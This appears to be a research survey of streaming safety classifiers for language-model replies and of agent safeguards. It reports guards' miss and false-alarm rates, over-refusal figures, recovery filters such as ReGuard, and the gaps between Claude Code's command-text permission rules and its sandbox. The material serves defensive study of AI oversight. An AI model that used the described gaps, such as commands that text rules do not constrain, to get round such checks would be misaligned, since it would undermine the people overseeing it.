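Training for partial text removed most of the extra false alarms. Guards trained this way missed 2 to 5% of harmful replies and, on average, needed only the first 18% of a reply's tokens to flag it. This is strong evidence that a guard built for complete replies shouldn't judge partial ones without further training. However, the test and training replies came from the same collection and had the same kind of labels, so the guards may do worse on other text.

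*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on its own test set, StreamSafe, which includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. WildGuard, a guard for complete replies, had an F1 score of 95.4 on whole texts (a measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms). But when it judged the same kind of text sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of safe replies at some point. Reasoning may make this worse, since a model can discuss a harmful request at length before declining it. On the four other test sets, WildGuard's false-alarm rate was 6 to 26%.

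Wang and colleagues compared two small guards of the same size and family, one that checks replies as they stream and one that reads complete replies. With GPT-4o writing the replies, the streaming guard's over-refusal rate on sensitive but harmless requests averaged 28.4%, against 17.1% for the other guard. But attacks meant to draw out harmful text also succeeded less often with the streaming guard (17.2% against 30.3%). The streaming guard was stricter overall, so missing context explains only part of the difference in over-refusal.

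### Judging the question instead of the answer

A streaming guard can also learn to ignore the reply. Lenin and colleagues tested their first version on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. In its training data, 98% of harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by classifying the prompt alone.

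Lenin and colleagues then added training pairs with one safe and one harmful reply to the same prompt. In an early attempt, different models wrote the two replies in each pair. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose to 88%, but the average F1 score on six public tests rose by only 0.16 points. They think the guard had partly learned to recognise the models' styles.

In the final version, the same model wrote both replies, and about half of the harmful ones began with safe text. After the researchers averaged the retrained guard's parameters with the original's, the F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6 and false alarms fell by 38%. The improvement may be smaller on new text, because they chose what to fix partly by studying errors on those six tests. The guard still missed 30% of the harmful replies in one of the tests.

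### Predicting the rest of the reply

Another approach is to estimate where a reply is heading. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) train a guard called StreamGuard to predict

V(x, y) = E[harm of the finished reply, given prompt x and partial reply y]

Four language models each write four continuations of the partial reply. An existing guard scores the 16 finished replies, and their average score is the training target. If 12 replies score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. The target corresponds to h(v), the probability of a valid ending in constrained decoding, except that a classifier judges the endings instead of a parser.

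Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful replies and counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence. They compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point where a reply has already become harmful.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms on safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
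| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed fewer harmful replies without raising more false alarms in a separate test of safe replies that resemble harmful ones. But in 91% of the harmful replies, the first sentence was already harmful, so the lower miss rate provides little evidence about replies that turn harmful later.

How cautious the guard is depends on how the continuations' scores are combined. When the target was the worst of the 16 scores instead of the average, on-time stops rose to 95.1%, but false alarms rose to 6.8%.

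Wang and colleagues use prediction only to check tokens that their streaming guard has already flagged. After a flag, a second version of the guard predicts a summary of the rest of the reply, reasons about the whole reply and gives its own verdict. The software stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". With GPT-4o, this reduced over-refusal from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the success rate of attacks rose only slightly, from 12.0% to 12.5%. The second verdict takes longer than the first, so more of a harmful reply could reach the user unless the software holds the text back until the check finishes.

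### Delay and leftover fragments

Yu and colleagues' guard checks a sentence or part of a sentence at a time, about 10 tokens on average, and the user sees only text that has passed. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to an average reply. Checking each chunk while the model writes the next adds 36 milliseconds plus the initial wait for the first chunk, at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. These figures come from replaying finished replies in a simulation.

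Across five test sets, the guard caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. One of the five, StreamSafe, comes from the same dataset as the guard's training examples.

Without such a buffer, the user has already seen the text that triggered the guard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) examined the fragments left when its output classifier stopped a reply midway. A language model judged 117 of them harmful, but the paper concludes that most stops came early enough to prevent significant harm. Cutting off a safe reply can cause problems too. If a guard stops first-aid instructions after the second step, the reader may never see the warning in the third.

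False-alarm rates can be much lower in ordinary use than on difficult test questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a first check that uses little computation sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The whole system refuses 0.05% of production traffic and adds 3.5% to computation. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its guards blocked 2.3 to 2.8% of replies in harmless real-world text traffic. The two systems saw different traffic, so these figures don't show which is more accurate.

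### Steering towards a safe outcome

Most guards respond to danger by refusing, which is the language-model version of an emergency stop. But if the model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act causes the crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats its guard, ReGuard, as a safety filter that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

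1. A margin function ℓ measures how far the world is from failure, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget.
2. A language model reads a text description of the situation z and estimates Q(z, a), the smallest margin that will follow action a if the agent then acts as safely as possible (FAITH's estimate with the sign reversed).
3. If Q is above zero, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes its own action.
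4. When ReGuard writes its action as text, it adds a multiple of Q to the original model's score for each token, so that the text stays readable but favours safe outcomes.

ReGuard learns Q by trial and error in a simulator.

A shopping cart shows why looking ahead matters. Suppose it contains items costing $30, $25, $20, $10 and $5, the budget is $50, and the agent may remove two items before checkout. Removing the $5 item first puts the budget out of reach, though it looks harmless. The lowest total the agent can then reach is $55, so the estimate for that action is −$5. If the agent removes the $30 item first, it can reach a total of $35, so the estimate is +$15.

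In the main experiment, a vehicle had to drive past obstacles without leaving the road. In the table, "full information" refers to a guard that has direct access to the simulator's state.

| Guard | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts about single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
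| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard has only 1 billion parameters, so training on outcomes helped a great deal. It still overestimated its ability to recover. It identified only 56% of the proposed actions from which it would fail to recover.

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a classifier that could only stop the car. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before a crash. Adding a recovery policy barely helped because the classifier checked just one action ahead, and recovery was often impossible by the time it detected danger. A robot whose filter ignores its stopping distance has the same problem.

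The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, compared with five for the model it was built from, but GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without extra training. When ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. But the researchers told ReGuard the correct steering action, so the test mainly measured whether it could phrase advice persuasively.

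All of these results come from simulations, and the method depends on simulating outcomes reliably. A simulator can total a shopping cart, but simulating what a stranger will do with medical advice is much harder, so the method suits agents with measurable effects better than general conversation.

### Changing an agent's tool call

Agents act through tool calls, structured requests that other software carries out. Suppose an agent asks to book the Grand Hotel and a reviewer changes the request to the Park Hotel. If its record still contains only the original request, the agent may email the traveller directions to the Grand.

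In an example from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, code inside the booking tool changes a hotel's name after the model has made its call. The agent receives information about the change only if the tool's result includes it. In another LangChain example, a reviewer can revise a call, which then runs just like an approved one. The agent gets a written message only if the reviewer sends feedback instead of a revision.

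LangChain's documentation advises reviewers to make only conservative edits, because after a large change the model may rethink its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected. It also warns against using the "respond" option to refuse an action, because the software treats the reviewer's message as a successful result. If a reviewer refused a file deletion this way, the agent could continue as if the file were gone.

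The evidence for these failures is thin. It consists of developers' warnings and code examples, which don't show how often agents go wrong after an edit or how much a clear result message would help. But the reasoning is sound, and it matches Kapoor and colleagues' argument that editing a robot's action can leave its model with a false record.

### Command text and its effects

A filter for agents that run commands on a computer can check a command's text or its effects. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does both. Its permission rules let users specify what the agent may do, and Anthropic's documentation describes prompts that show a command before it runs. Its sandbox limits what running commands can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, which Anthropic says also apply to every program a command starts.

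A text rule doesn't control the effects of the commands it allows. According to slides from UT Austin, permission rules don't constrain what a program does once it is running, and bans on command strings are protection against accidents.

Suppose a text rule asks the user before any delete command, and the sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder. The two controls then handle these cases differently:

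| What the agent does | Text rule | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Issues a command to delete the user's home folder | Asks first | Blocks it |
| Runs a test program that clears a folder outside the project | No reaction | Blocks it |
| Deletes a temporary file in the project | Asks first | Allows it |
| Runs a program that overwrites the only copy of a report in the project | No reaction | Allows it |

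The sandbox matches "do not delete the user's files" better because it acts on the files themselves. It still enforces a different rule, "do not change anything outside this folder". The operating system handles overwriting the only copy of a report the same way as overwriting a draft. A backup would help because it makes the overwrite reversible.

According to a table from the University of Vermont, the sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which the permission rules govern. Anthropic also keeps some text rules active inside the sandbox, so commands to delete the home folder or other critical locations still trigger a prompt, even when the sandbox lets other commands run without one.

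When an agent uploads code to GitHub, the operating system can detect the network connection but not whether the upload changes the right branch (a separate line of work on the code), because that depends on the content of the request. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that checks the branch before it adds the login token and forwards the request. The proxy can enforce this limit because branch names appear in a fixed format, but it is much harder to identify the meaning of a paragraph of advice.
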